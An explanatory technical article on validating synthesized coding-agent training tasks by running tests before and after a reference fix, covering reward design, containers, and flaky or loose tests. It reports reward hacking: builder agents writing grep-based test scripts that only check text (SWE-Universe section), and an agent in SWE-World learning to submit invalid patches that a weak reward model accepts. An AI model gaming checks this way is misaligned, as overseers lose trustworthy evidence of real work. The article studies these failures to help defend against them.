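# Execution-based validation of synthesized software-engineering training tasks

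## What a training task contains and what its tests are for

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to read and edit files and run shell commands in a software project. Developers train coding agents on collections of practice tasks. Each task asks for one change to an existing code base, and a set of tests decides whether the agent's change counts as a success. Execution-based validation screens tasks by running these tests before a task enters the training set. The task's builder runs them on the broken code and again on the repaired code, and discards the task if the results are not as expected. Automatic pipelines now produce hundreds of thousands of tasks, far more than people could check by reading, so builders depend heavily on these runs.

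### The parts of a task

Take an invented example. A small Python library has a function, `parse_duration`, that turns a text such as "1h30m" into a number of seconds. A user reports that "1h 30m", with a space, gives 3,600 instead of 5,400. A developer repairs the function and submits the change as a pull request, a proposed set of edits that the project's maintainers review and merge. The pull request also adds a test:

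```python
def test_space_between_units():
    assert parse_duration("1h 30m") == 5400
```

A task made from this episode has six parts.

| Part | What it is | In the example | Does the agent see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository snapshot | The project's files as they stood just before the fix | The library, bug included | Yes |
| Container | An isolated software environment with everything the project needs to run | Python and the library's dependencies | Yes, it works inside it |
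| Issue | A written account of what is wrong or missing | "`parse_duration` ignores everything after a space: '1h 30m' gives 3600, not 5400" | Yes |
| Gold patch | The reference fix | The developer's edit to the function | No |
| Test patch | The part of the pull request that adds or changes test files | `test_space_between_units` | No |
| Grading tests | The tests whose results decide the reward | The new test and the library's older tests of durations | Only the older ones, which are already in the snapshot |

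*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives the model the code base and the issue but withholds the fix and the new tests. The agent works in the container until it submits its answer or reaches its step limit. A grading program then extracts the agent's edits as a patch, applies them and the test patch to a clean copy of the snapshot, and runs the grading tests. One complete attempt is called a rollout, and its recorded steps form a trajectory.

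### Two groups of tests and one reward

A fail-to-pass test, such as `test_space_between_units` in the example, fails on the buggy code and passes once the gold patch is applied. A pass-to-pass test passes both before and after the patch. The library's older test that "45m" gives 2,700 seconds is a pass-to-pass test, and it would catch an agent that fixes the handling of spaces but breaks the handling of minutes. Jimenez and colleagues found that the median SWE-bench task has 51 pass-to-pass tests and one fail-to-pass test, so in a typical task only one test checks whether the agent has done everything the issue asks.

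Builders sort the tests into these groups by running them on both the buggy code and the fixed code. Under this two-run check, they keep a task only if at least one test is fail-to-pass. A check's yield is the share of candidate tasks that pass it. Jimenez and colleagues extracted 11,407 candidates from pull requests and kept 2,294 after installation, test runs and related filters, a yield of about 20%.

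The usual reward is all or nothing. For a patch $p$, let $o_t(p)$ be 1 if test $t$ passes with the patch applied and 0 if it does not, and let $F$ and $P$ be the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests. Then

$$R(p) = \prod_{t \,\in\, F \cup P} o_t(p),$$

which is 1 only if every test in both groups passes. *SWE-Master* (2026) states the rule in these terms, and Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeLift*, call it the standard recipe. Builders differ on details. In SWE-bench a test that is missing from the output counts as failed. Together AI, for its agent DeepSWE, runs only a selected sample of the tests and gives 0 to any patch that needs more than five minutes.

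Partial credit works poorly when pass-to-pass tests far outnumber fail-to-pass tests. On a task with one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, an agent that changes nothing passes 51 of 52 and would receive a reward of 0.98. When Xu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on the raw share of passing tests, its performance soon collapsed. Training with the all-or-nothing rule raised the same model's score from 26.0% to 34.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks that people checked by hand. Their own scheme, which gives more weight to tests that more kinds of patches fail, reached 38.3%, so the standard rule is probably not the best one. But a better weighting still relies on the test results, so any flaws in the tests carry over to the reward.

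Both kinds of reward also rely on a test's result depending only on the patch. A flaky test can give different results on different runs of the same code, so the reward depends partly on chance.

### How the verdict enters training

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts it toward whatever earned reward. The test verdict is that reward. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, sampled ten rollouts per task and compared each with the rest of its group. Leaving aside a penalty for overlong runs, rollout $i$ gets the advantage

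$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R + \delta},$$

where $\bar{R}$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the ten rewards and $\delta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The update makes the tokens of a trajectory more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose three of the ten rollouts pass. Each of them gets an advantage of about +1.53, and each of the seven failures gets about −0.65. If one of the three is a wrong fix that passed because the tests were too weak, it gets the same +1.53 as the two correct ones. If one of the seven is a correct fix that the tests wrongly rejected, training pushes the model away from it as strongly as from a nonsensical one. And if passing requires something that nobody could infer from the issue, all ten rollouts are likely to fail, in which case every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing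 from them.

Builders also use the verdict to filter training data. An agent attempts many tasks, and the builder keeps only the trajectories whose patches pass, then trains a model to imitate them, which is a form of fine-tuning. Golubev and colleagues did this before reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on 6,548 passing trajectories raised a 72-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified from about 11% to about 20%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 39%. The trajectories can also come from a stronger model. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet make 17,906 attempts, of which 36% passed, and fine-tuned a smaller model on 5,016 of the passing ones. The smaller model scored 40.2% on the same benchmark.

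When tests are used to filter training data, accepting a wrong fix is worse than rejecting a correct one. Rejecting a correct fix removes a good example but adds nothing wrong to the data, although the remaining examples may lean toward solutions that resemble the gold patch. A wrong fix that passes the tests enters the data as an example of a correct solution. Rajan's *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) counts 324 such wrong fixes among those 5,016 trajectories, about 6%. Language models made the judgments, so the figure is an estimate.

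A faulty test in a benchmark distorts a score, but the maintainers can correct the test and rescore the stored patches. In training, the error is harder to correct because the test's verdict has already shaped the model's weights. Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) say in *SWE-rebench* that they rated the quality of issues and tests in a dataset meant for reinforcement learning because an agent can do the work properly and still be penalized for a flaw in the task.

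### Mined tasks, injected bugs and the growth of the datasets

The `parse_duration` task is a mined task, meaning it comes from a past pull request or commit that fixed or added something. In an injected-bug task, the builder deliberately puts a fault into working code and asks the agent to remove it. The gold patch reverses that change.

The developer of a mined fix usually wrote its fail-to-pass tests for that very change. The fail-to-pass tests for an injected bug are existing project tests that the bug happens to break. Because no user reported the injected bug, a language model has to write the issue.

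The method starts with SWE-bench, a set of tasks mined from 12 Python repositories and built to evaluate models. The best model of 2023 solved under 2% of the tasks. Jimenez and colleagues also released about 19,000 training examples, but without environments to run them in. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first training set of real tasks with such environments. The set contains 2,438 tasks from 11 repositories and took roughly 200 hours of manual work and 10,000 CPU core-hours to build.

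Much of the work since then has aimed to remove the manual work and the dependence on tidy pull requests. In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) mined individual commits instead of pull requests, had a model write the issues, and generated tests for commits that had none, which gave them 8,135 tasks. SWE-smith injected bugs, for example by having a model rewrite functions, and produced 50,137 tasks from 128 repositories for about $1,360. All its tasks from one repository share a container, so its environments take up 295 gigabytes, compared with 6 terabytes for SWE-Gym, which has far fewer tasks. Badertdinov and colleagues also mined tasks, but had a language model work out the installation steps, and collected 21,336 tasks from 3,468 repositories.

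The datasets of 2026 are larger still. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) offers more than 32,000 tasks in 20 programming languages with ready-made containers, and over 120,000 more with installation instructions. *daVinci-Env* (2026) has 45,320 Python environments drawn from about 12,800 repositories. *SWE-Universe* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, reports 807,693 environments mined from pull requests. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) reports about 800,000 tasks and describes a pipeline that uses both mined pull requests and synthesized bugs. At the rate of manual work that SWE-Gym needed, 800,000 tasks would take more than 65,000 hours. Screening therefore has to be automatic, and nearly all builders include the two-run check.

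### Two programs out of many

The two-run check runs the tests on only two programs, the unmodified snapshot and the snapshot with the gold patch. It establishes that the tests fail on the first and pass on the second, or in the notation above, that $R(\text{no change}) = 0$ and $R(\text{gold}) = 1$. But training requires $R(p)$ to be correct for every patch $p$ the agent might submit, meaning 1 if $p$ resolves the issue and 0 if it does not.

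Go back to `parse_duration`, and suppose that an agent changes the function so that it reads past one space and stops at the next.

| Patch | Does it do what the issue asks? | Reward | Does the two-run check run it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | No | 0 | Yes |
| Gold patch: read the whole text | Yes | 1 | Yes |
| Read up to the second space | No: "1h 30m 10s" loses its ten seconds | 1 | No |

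The tests in this task are loose, which means that they accept at least one patch that does not do what the issue asks. Tests can just as easily be over-strict, which means that they reject at least one patch that does what the issue asks. Suppose the issue also asked for an error when the text after the space makes no sense, and the test patch required the exact message "unknown unit: x" for the input "1h 30x". The buggy code raises no error there, and the gold patch raises one with that wording, so the test is fail-to-pass and the task passes the check. An agent that raises a suitable error in different words gets 0. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) warns that such tests can reward resemblance to a reference solution that the agent has never seen.

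Both faults can arise without carelessness. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer who writes tests for a pull request already has the fix. The developer wants the tests to catch the bug if it returns, and has no reason to think up wrong fixes and write tests that reject them. The issue is written before the fix and often omits details that the tests later require.

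The two-run check does not use the issue text, so it would still pass if a builder swapped in the issue from another task. Similar mismatches occur in mined data because pull requests often bundle several changes. In a sample of 400 rewarded rollouts on SWE-rebench V2 tasks, *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* found two tasks whose tests covered only unrelated work from the same pull request, so a patch that ignored the issue earned full reward.

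The audits so far suggest that these failures are not rare. Liu and colleagues report that a plausible wrong patch still got full reward on nearly a third of the 17,861 tasks that had passed their two-run check. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) finds over-strict tests in 1,091 of 2,265 SWE-Gym tasks, though the two families of models used as judges gave conflicting verdicts on 128 of those. Both audits relied partly on language models for their verdicts, so the exact rates deserve some caution. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) examines 82,579 candidate patches for 619 tasks and concludes that generated tests that accept the reference patch do not necessarily classify other patches correctly.

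Reinforcement learning makes loose tests more dangerous than their number suggests, because an agent's patches change as it learns. If a shortcut appears in one rollout out of ten and earns reward, it becomes increasingly likely with further updates. Tests that rejected every wrong patch from the untrained model can therefore accept wrong patches from the same model a few hundred updates later.

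## Building a container in which the tests run repeatably

The two-run check treats every difference between its two test runs as an effect of the gold patch, which is valid only if nothing else changed between the runs. For training, the tests must also give the same results months later, on other machines, with hundreds of rollouts running at once. A container provides most, but not all, of this repeatability.

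### From base image to test command

A container starts from an image, a stored copy of a file system that holds the operating system's files, a language runtime and the installed packages. With Docker, the usual container software, the builder writes a recipe called a Dockerfile, and Docker carries it out line by line. For the `parse_duration` library it might look like this:

```dockerfile
FROM python:3.11-slim
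WORKDIR /testbed
COPY requirements.lock .
RUN pip install -r requirements.lock
COPY snapshot/ .
RUN pip install --no-deps -e .
```

The first line sets the base image, which here supplies Python 3.11. Old projects often need old toolchains, so builders keep a range of base images. For SWE-rebench V2, Badertdinov and colleagues prepared separate Java images with versions 11, 17 and 21 of the Java development kit. OpenSWE, the pipeline behind *daVinci-Env*, has base images for Python 2.7 and for every version from 3.5 to 3.14. In its pilot study, downloading Python during each build had caused frequent timeouts.

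The file `requirements.lock` lists every package with an exact version number, but many projects have no such list. A snapshot from 2019 may require only `numpy>=1.15`, and an installer run today may fetch a recent NumPy, which no longer has `np.float`, a name that much code of that time used. The tests then crash for a reason unrelated to the issue, and whoever builds the container has to work out which versions are compatible. A stored image keeps its packages unchanged, so the pinned versions matter mainly when someone rebuilds it. In SWE-rebench V2, tasks with finished images are therefore less likely to break than those with only installation instructions, which can stop working when a package changes or disappears.

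The last two lines copy in the snapshot and install the library. OpenSWE copies from a local store of repositories instead of cloning from GitHub, which avoids rate limits and network failures. The builder also has to remove later commits from the copied history, because they contain the fix. The `-e` flag installs the library in development mode, so that Python imports it from the working directory. Without it, the installer puts a second copy elsewhere, and the tests may import that copy, in which case neither the gold patch nor the agent's changes would affect the results. OpenSWE's prompts require development mode for Python packages.

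The order of lines in a Dockerfile affects build speed. Docker saves the result of each line as a layer and reuses it as long as that line and everything before it stay the same. Dependency lists need far more revisions than the base, so the lines that set up the base go first. OpenSWE also keeps a finished image until its Dockerfile changes, which made a round about five times faster when only the test script had to be redone.

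The test command goes into a separate script that runs the tests and records the results as a single exit code or a report on each test. Small mistakes in this script cause errors that go unnoticed. For example, if the script does not activate the right Python environment, the tests run with different packages from the ones the builder installed. In Scala and other Java virtual machine languages, the names and order of tests in the printed output can vary between runs, so Badertdinov and colleagues have the test runner write a structured XML report where possible.

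Finally, the builder deletes the working container and runs the whole recipe again from scratch. An hour spent getting a project to run probably included steps that the script does not record, such as installing a package by hand or setting an environment variable. Badertdinov and colleagues re-run both the installation and the test suite to catch these omissions. Even a carefully made benchmark can fail when someone else runs it. *SWT-Bench* (2024), which reuses the 2,294 tasks of SWE-bench, excluded 311 of them, nearly 14%, because the gold patch produced errors or did not reliably pass its own tests.

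### What the container leaves free

An image fixes files, including packages, compilers, configuration and the snapshot. A container started from it still shares the host's processor and clock, and can usually reach the network unless the builder blocks access. A test that relies on a certificate that expires in 2027 will start failing that year whatever the agent does. A test that calls a web service fails when the service is down. Random numbers differ from run to run unless the test sets a seed, and so does the order in which Python iterates over a set of strings unless the builder fixes the environment variable `PYTHONHASHSEED`.

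The builder can address some causes of inconsistent test results in advance. Badertdinov and colleagues put all dependencies into the image so that no test run has to download a package, and they flag tasks that depend on outside services. Other causes become apparent only when results change between runs, so *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) repeats its validation several times and keeps only the tasks with consistent results.

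Machine load becomes a bigger problem as pipelines grow. The builder runs many containers at once, and by default Docker doesn't limit how much processor time or memory each one uses. Suppose a slow test unrelated to the issue times out on the buggy code while the machine is busy, then passes on the fixed code a few minutes later. The two-run check records it as a fail-to-pass test, and the agent's reward then depends partly on how busy the machine is. OpenSWE therefore binds each container to four dedicated processor cores and limits it to 24 GB of memory and 200 GB of storage. Training needs comparable limits, since a test that uses 20 GB of memory will pass validation under this cap and then fail on a cluster that allows only 16 GB.

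### One image per task or one per repository

SWE-bench builds an image for every task, because each task has its own snapshot and older snapshots need older packages. For SWE-smith, Yang and colleagues instead got one recent version of each repository running first, then created many bugs in it. They estimate that 50,000 tasks would need 50 to 150 terabytes of storage with SWE-bench's method, compared with 295 gigabytes for SWE-smith. They describe this as a 500-fold difference, but that is true only at the top of the range, and the difference at the bottom is about 170-fold.

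SWE-smith saves storage by using 128 images, one per repository, instead of 50,000. Its images total 295 gigabytes, or 2.3 gigabytes each, which is within the 1 to 3 gigabytes estimated for each image in the SWE-bench design. Sharing an image among a repository's tasks also saves labor. Yang and colleagues spent about seven minutes per repository extracting the installation steps from an agent's log and another minute writing code to read the test output. The whole dataset took one person about 20 hours, a tenth of the manual work behind SWE-Gym.

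A setup that works for a project's latest commit may not work for one from three years ago, so Yang and colleagues do not check out old commits. To recreate a bug from the project's history, they show a language model the pull request and ask it to undo the change in the current code. Each attempt cost about 5.5 cents, more than with any of their other methods, and only a third of the attempts broke a test.

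A fault in a shared image can also affect every task that uses it. For example, a package missing from the image for pandas, a data-analysis library, could affect all 2,277 of SWE-smith's pandas tasks. Yang and colleagues accepted a project's image only if more than 80% of the project's existing tests passed. Almost a fifth of the tests may therefore fail before anyone injects a bug, and tests that always fail cannot detect one.

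SWE-rebench V2 uses one installation recipe per repository but a separate snapshot for each task. An agent works out the recipe on the most recent task's snapshot, and the pipeline reuses it for all the older snapshots. Those that need a different recipe presumably fail validation and are dropped, which would bias the dataset toward recent code.

Separate images can also take up less than their full size, because Docker stores each layer only once, however many images use it. *SWE-Universe* relies on this to keep its hundreds of thousands of images in a cloud registry, where they share common base layers.

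### Letting agents do the setup

For SWE-bench, people worked out by hand how to install each version of each project, which Yang and colleagues call the most costly step of making that dataset. An agent can instead read the project's documentation and configuration files, try an installation, and revise it in response to error messages. In SWE-rebench V2, the agent succeeds when the project's test suite runs without infrastructure or dependency failures.

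Badertdinov and colleagues measured the benefit of trial and error by running each method ten times on 103 tasks. A fixed pipeline, without an agent that explores the project interactively, succeeded in 12.1% of attempts, and the best agent in 27.1%. The agent succeeded at least once on 62.7% of the tasks. If all tasks had been equally hard, that figure would have been about 96%, so the tasks must vary greatly in difficulty. Although the agent failed all ten attempts on more than a third of the tasks, retrying is still worthwhile in SWE-rebench V2 because one working setup serves every task from the same repository.

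*SWE-Factory* (2025) divides the work among four agents. One collects information about the project, one writes the Dockerfile and one writes the test script. The fourth analyzes the test run and either accepts the setup or tells one or more of the others to try again, with advice on what to change. The loop runs for at most five rounds. With GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, the agents made 337 valid tasks from 671 issues at $0.047 each.

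In an earlier version of the paper, which used the same issues, the builder declared 384 setups finished, but 115 of them failed a manual check, leaving 269 valid tasks. Success also varied by programming language, with the same model producing valid tasks from 54% of the TypeScript issues but only 28.5% of the Java ones.

Some pipelines cost far more than a few cents. OpenSWE spent $891,000 on 45,320 environments, or nearly $20 each. SWE-Factory's figure covers model calls and evaluation on 12 popular projects, while OpenSWE accepted any Python repository with at least five GitHub stars. OpenSWE's 64-machine cluster processed about 572,000 pull requests, roughly a dozen for every environment it kept, so much of the money must have gone to candidates that yielded no usable environment.

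### Missing files and stale programs

A setup can run without errors and still test the wrong thing. Pillow, one of SWE-Factory's 12 projects, is a Python image library, and many of its tests open an image file. A pull request fixing a Pillow bug may therefore add a new image along with the new test. An ordinary text diff omits the contents of such binary files and shows only that they differ. *SWE-Factory* reports missing binary test files in 30.43% of the Pillow instances.

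The resulting test patch either cannot be applied or leaves the test without a picture it needs. In the second case, the test fails on both the buggy and the fixed code, so the builder discards a good task. If only some of the new tests need the missing files, the builder may keep the task with fewer tests than the developers wrote, which makes it easier for a wrong patch to pass. The pictures are still in the project's repository, and SWE-Factory's pipeline recovers them automatically.

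Compiled languages such as C and C++ have a similar problem, because their tests run a program compiled from the source code. A patch changes only the source, so unless the project is rebuilt, the tests still run the old, buggy program and the gold patch appears to do nothing. In SWE-rebench V2, the setup agent inserts commands that rebuild the project after the patch. The script that grades rollouts needs the same commands, or a correct patch scores 0.

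### Test scripts that run no tests

The agent that builds the container often also writes the script that tests whether the container works. *SWE-Universe* gives its builder agent two commands that switch the repository between the buggy and fixed states. The pipeline runs each submitted script in both states, and the agent must write another unless the script fails on the buggy code and succeeds on the fixed code. On a held-out set of pull requests, this feedback raised the success rate from 82.6% to 94%.

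But the condition leaves open how the script tells the two states apart. Suppose that the gold patch for `parse_duration` removes the spaces with `text.replace(" ", "")`. Then this one-line script meets the condition perfectly:

```bash
grep -q 'replace(" ", "")' duration.py
```

The command `grep` searches the file for that text and returns exit code 0 if it finds it and 1 if not. The script fails on the buggy code and succeeds on the fixed code without running any Python. It is useless as a source of reward because it gives a reward of 0 to a correct fix with different wording and a reward of 1 to an agent that types the text into a comment.

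The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* says that builder agents "exploit superficial verification shortcuts". *SWE-Universe*, from the same team, describes a script for a Scala project that used `grep` to look for the expected code structures in the source. The team's main countermeasure is a detector, a language model that reads each script while the builder agent is still working. If the script only checks text, the attempt counts as a failure and the agent has to find another way. The team also fine-tuned its own builder model on successful builds that the detector had not flagged.

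*SWE-Universe* compares this model with others on 320 pull requests in many programming languages. The published percentages convert into these counts:

| Builder model | Scripts that met the condition | Flagged by the detector | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 274 | 32 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 272 | 23 | 8% |
| Qwen-Next-80A3 (fine-tuned) | 264 | 13 | 5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 232 | 9 | 4% |
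| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 178 | 22 | 12% |

Under the two-run condition alone, Claude Sonnet 4 ranks first. When the flagged scripts are excluded, it falls to third and the fine-tuned model ranks first, but the fine-tuned model's lead over Claude Opus 4.5 is only two pull requests out of 320, too small to mean much. The fine-tuned model had a lower share of shortcuts than the two Claude models. Gemini 3 Pro's share was slightly lower still, though it also built fewer environments.

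All these counts depend on the detector. In production the same fine-tuned model writes the scripts and inspects them, so a shortcut it does not recognize could get through both stages. If one script in a hundred got through this way, about 8,000 of the dataset's roughly 800,000 tasks would lack a working test. The team also runs a quality-assurance agent over the finished tasks to find unclear issues, mismatched containers and tests that do not fit the issue. On a set of tasks labeled by people, that agent was right 79% of the time.

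OpenSWE has a similar safeguard, in which an agent reads the logs of successful runs and looks for hardcoded exit codes and other ways of avoiding real test execution. A check that takes less compute might catch many of these scripts without a language model. The builder could apply the gold patch, insert a deliberate crash at the top of the changed function and run the script again. A script that still succeeds has probably never called the function.

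### Replacing the container with a model

Because containers take so much effort, *SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) tried to train agents without them. The agent reads and edits files in an ordinary file system, which needs no special setup. When it runs a program, a language model predicts the program's output and exit code. When it submits its patch, a second model reads the patch and the tests, predicts the test report, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Both models, unlike the agent, have access to the gold patch. The method still depends on some containers, because both models learned from rollouts recorded in real ones.

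The simulated environment works surprisingly well for producing trajectories to imitate. A model fine-tuned on 5,700 of its trajectories scored 52.2% on SWE-bench Verified, and one fine-tuned on the same number from real containers scored 51.4%. The method can also use projects that nobody has managed to build. Sun and colleagues collected 16,600 new tasks from 3,763 repositories.

The predictions are much less reliable than test runs. An agent solved 68.4% of SWE-bench Verified with real program output and 60.2% with simulated output. The best reward model agreed with the real tests on 77% of patches. It accepted 81% of the patches that passed the tests, and 78% of the patches it accepted were ones that passed. These figures imply that about 55% of the patches in the comparison passed, and that the model accepted about 27% of those that failed.

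The second number matters most when the agent is weak or the tasks are hard. If a share $q$ of the agent's patches would pass the real tests, then the share of rewarded patches that would pass is

$$\frac{0.81\,q}{0.81\,q + 0.27\,(1-q)}.$$

At $q = 0.55$ this is close to the reported 78%. At $q = 0.1$ it is 25%, so three out of four rewards would go to patches that fail the tests. The calculation assumes that the model's error rates stay the same on harder tasks, and they could well be higher.

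An agent trained with reinforcement learning can learn to exploit such errors. In one run, Sun and colleagues used a weaker reward model that judged patches without first reasoning through the tests. After about 20 training steps, the agent's trajectories became much shorter because it had learned to submit short, invalid patches that the reward model accepted. With a reward model that reasoned first, training stayed stable, and the agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 52.0% to 55.0%.

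The simulated environment also leaves no way to check the task itself. The two-run check requires a project that builds, and without that check, a task with the wrong gold patch or a broken test would enter training unnoticed.

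## Running the tests before and after the fix

Once the container works, the builder can carry out the two-run check. For a mined task it has six steps.

1. Split the pull request by file. Changes to test files become the test patch, and all other changes become the gold patch.
2. Start a fresh container with the snapshot and apply the test patch.
3. Run the tests and record the result of each one.
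4. Apply the gold patch as well, and rebuild the project if it needs compiling.
5. Run the same tests again with the same command.
6. Compare the two results of each test, and keep the task if at least one test is fail-to-pass.

The test patch must be applied before the first run. Otherwise that run would use only the old tests, which the project's developers had probably already seen pass.

The first step, separating the tests from the fix, can go wrong. For SWE-rebench V2, Badertdinov and colleagues treat a file as a test file if its path contains "test" or "e2e" (end-to-end). As written, this pattern also matches a file called `latest.py`. If the developers fixed the bug in such a file, the fix becomes part of the test patch, the new tests pass in both runs, and the builder loses a good task.

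The opposite mistake, wrongly classifying a test as fail-to-pass, does more harm. Rust projects often keep unit tests in the same file as the code, so these tests end up in the gold patch. They are absent from the first run and pass in the second, so a pipeline that counts absent tests as failed will classify them as fail-to-pass. The grading program applies the test patch and the agent's changes but not the gold patch, so these tests are missing from every rollout and even a perfect fix gets 0. Badertdinov and colleagues flag tasks whose solution files contain tests.

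With the test patch in place for both runs, and with $o_t(p)$ again standing for the result of test $t$ under patch $p$, the two groups of grading tests are

$$F = \{\,t : o_t(\text{no change}) = 0,\; o_t(\text{gold}) = 1\,\},$$

$$P = \{\,t : o_t(\text{no change}) = 1,\; o_t(\text{gold}) = 1\,\}.$$

Both sets contain only tests that pass with the gold patch, so on these results the gold patch gets full reward by construction. The remaining check is whether $F$ contains at least one test, because if it is empty, an agent that changes nothing also gets full reward.

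### Five tests from one pull request

Suppose the pull request for `parse_duration` also adds a function, `parse_list`, that reads several durations separated by commas. The library's suite, cut down to five tests, gives these results:

| Test | Before the fix | After the fix | Cause | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `test_space_between_units` | Fail | Pass | The gold patch fixes the bug | $F$ |
| `test_minutes_only` | Pass | Pass | The change does not affect it | $P$ |
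| `test_local_time` | Fail | Fail | The container has no time-zone data | Neither |
| `test_trailing_text` | Pass | Fail | It expects "1h later" to give 3,600, but the new code reads the whole text and raises an error | Neither |
| `test_parse_list` | Error | Pass | It imports `parse_list`, which the gold patch adds | $F$, if errors count as failures |

The first test is enough to admit the task under the usual rule, and the second joins it in grading.

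`test_local_time` fails whatever the agent does, so it cannot help with grading. A pipeline that keeps results for each test can leave it out. The first SWE-rebench was stricter. Badertdinov and colleagues ran only the tests from the test patch and required every one that failed before the fix to pass afterwards. If the pull request had added `test_local_time`, they would have discarded the whole task. This rule removes some usable tasks, but a new test that still fails with the developers' own fix is a sign that the container is incomplete, and the same fault may affect other tests less visibly.

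`test_trailing_text` can't stay among the grading tests either, because the gold patch would then get 0. Here the gold patch changes the old behavior, perhaps on purpose. A test can also go from pass to fail because it is flaky or because only half of the gold patch was applied. The first SWE-rebench rejected a task if any test in the test patch went from pass to fail. A more lenient builder can drop a single test of this kind and keep the task, but the remaining tests may no longer check that behavior. If dozens of tests go from pass to fail, the second run probably went wrong, and discarding the task is safer.

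### Errors before the fix

A test fails when it runs and gets a wrong answer. It ends in an error when something stops it before it can compare answers. `test_parse_list` ends in an error because the function the agent is supposed to write is missing. But a missing package or a database that has not finished starting can also cause an error, and neither is related to the issue.

If the environment stays broken, the test ends in an error in both runs and is discarded. The results are misleading when the problem disappears between the runs. For example, the database may have started by the second run, or the gold patch may add a package to the project's dependency list and the script may reinstall the dependencies after applying it. Every test that needs the package then goes from error to pass, even if it checks code that the pull request never changed.

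One error can also hide the results of other tests. Pytest, the most common Python test runner, imports all the test files before running any tests, and by default one failed import stops the whole run. In the example, `test_parse_list` would prevent the other four tests from running on the buggy code. A pipeline that counts missing results as failures would then put `test_minutes_only` in $F$ and fail to detect that `test_trailing_text` used to pass. The option `--continue-on-collection-errors` makes pytest run the files it can import, and the results in the table assume the builder has set it.

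In compiled languages, one call to a missing function can stop the whole test program from compiling, which leaves no test results from the run before the fix. A pipeline that needs results from both runs has to discard such a task. This removes many feature requests, because tests for a new feature usually call functions that do not exist yet.

To keep these tasks, Wang, Ramalho and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench++*, run the tests in three states of the repository:

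| State | Test patch applied? | Gold patch applied? |
|---|---|---|
| Base | No | No |
| Before | Yes | No |
| After | Yes | Yes |

If the before state builds, its test results are compared with those of the after state in the usual way. If it fails to build because the tests refer to something the pull request introduces, the failure is treated as a sign that the feature is missing. The fail-to-pass tests are then the newly added tests that pass in the after state.

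Running the base state helps distinguish a missing feature from a broken environment. The before state differs from the base only in its test files, so if the base builds and the before state does not, something in those files must have caused the failure. If the base does not build either, the environment is the more likely cause. The base run can also show which older tests passed before the pull request, which cannot be learned from a before state that fails to build.

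The build may fail on the old code because the new test files refer to a testing package that the pull request also adds, even if no feature is missing. A failed build also hides which of the new tests depend on the feature. If a pull request adds ten tests and only one calls the new function, all ten count as fail-to-pass, although the other nine might have passed on the old code. The count therefore overstates how thoroughly the tests check the feature. And because the tests call the new function by name, a correct solution that uses a different name won't compile with them.

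The approach produces a different mix of tasks. In a sample of 488 tasks that Wang and colleagues annotated by hand, 38.5% of the issues were feature requests, compared with about 9% in SWE-bench. The third state probably accounts for only part of this difference, because the two datasets also draw on different projects and languages.

### The whole suite or only the changed test files

The procedure doesn't specify which tests to run. For SWE-rebench V2, Badertdinov and colleagues always run the project's full test suite, because a fix can break code far from the bug. Suppose the library has a scheduler that uses `parse_duration` and needs the number of seconds as an integer. An agent that makes the function return 5400.0 instead of 5400 passes every test in `test_duration.py`, since Python treats the two as equal, but it breaks the scheduler. Only the scheduler's tests would detect this.

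Badertdinov and colleagues ran seven models three times each on 300 of their tasks and found attempts that fixed the issue but failed tests of unrelated code. They consider many of these failures justified because the patches caused real regressions. They label the affected tasks so that a trainer can exclude them at first and add them later.

The first SWE-rebench ran only the tests from the test patch, and OpenSWE runs only the test files that its agent has linked to the issue. A changed test file usually contains older tests as well, so a partial run can still catch some regressions. The main advantage of a partial run is speed, especially in training, where every rollout needs a test run. If the full suite takes ten minutes, grading ten rollouts on each of 1,000 tasks takes about 1,670 hours of machine time. If running only the changed files takes ten seconds, it takes about 28 hours.

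A larger suite also has more stray failures. Suppose each test fails by chance once in 10,000 runs, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of $n$ tests fails by chance in a run is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^n.$$

Under the all-or-nothing rule, a correct patch would get 0 in 0.2% of cases with 20 tests and in 18% of cases with 2,000 tests.

Stray failures can also let bad tasks in. If a pull request's new tests already pass on the buggy code, the task should fail the check. But if any of the 2,000 tests happens to fail in the first run and pass in the second, it looks like a fail-to-pass test, and the builder keeps the task. With the same numbers, this happens in about 18% of such cases. Repeating the runs reduces the risk, as does requiring at least one fail-to-pass test to come from a file in the test patch.

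The builder can run the full suite a few times during validation, then store the fail-to-pass tests and a fast, reliable selection of the pass-to-pass tests for grading during training. Grading would still miss regressions that only the omitted tests catch, but the builder would know which tests it had left out.

### Reading results from printed output

To compare the runs test by test, the pipeline has to turn the test runner's output into a list of test names and results. It usually does this with a log parser, a small program that searches the output for patterns such as "PASSED" followed by a test name. One parser rarely works for every project, because test runners print results in different formats and a project may switch runners or versions over time.

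Small errors in a parser can corrupt the groups. Pytest can run one test with several inputs, and it adds each input to the test's name, as in `test_parse[1h 30m]` and `test_parse[1h 45m]`. If a parser reads the name only up to the first space, both become `test_parse[1h`, and the later result overwrites the earlier one, which can hide a failure. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that SWE-bench's parser, which relies on fixed text patterns, fails to read many test cases.

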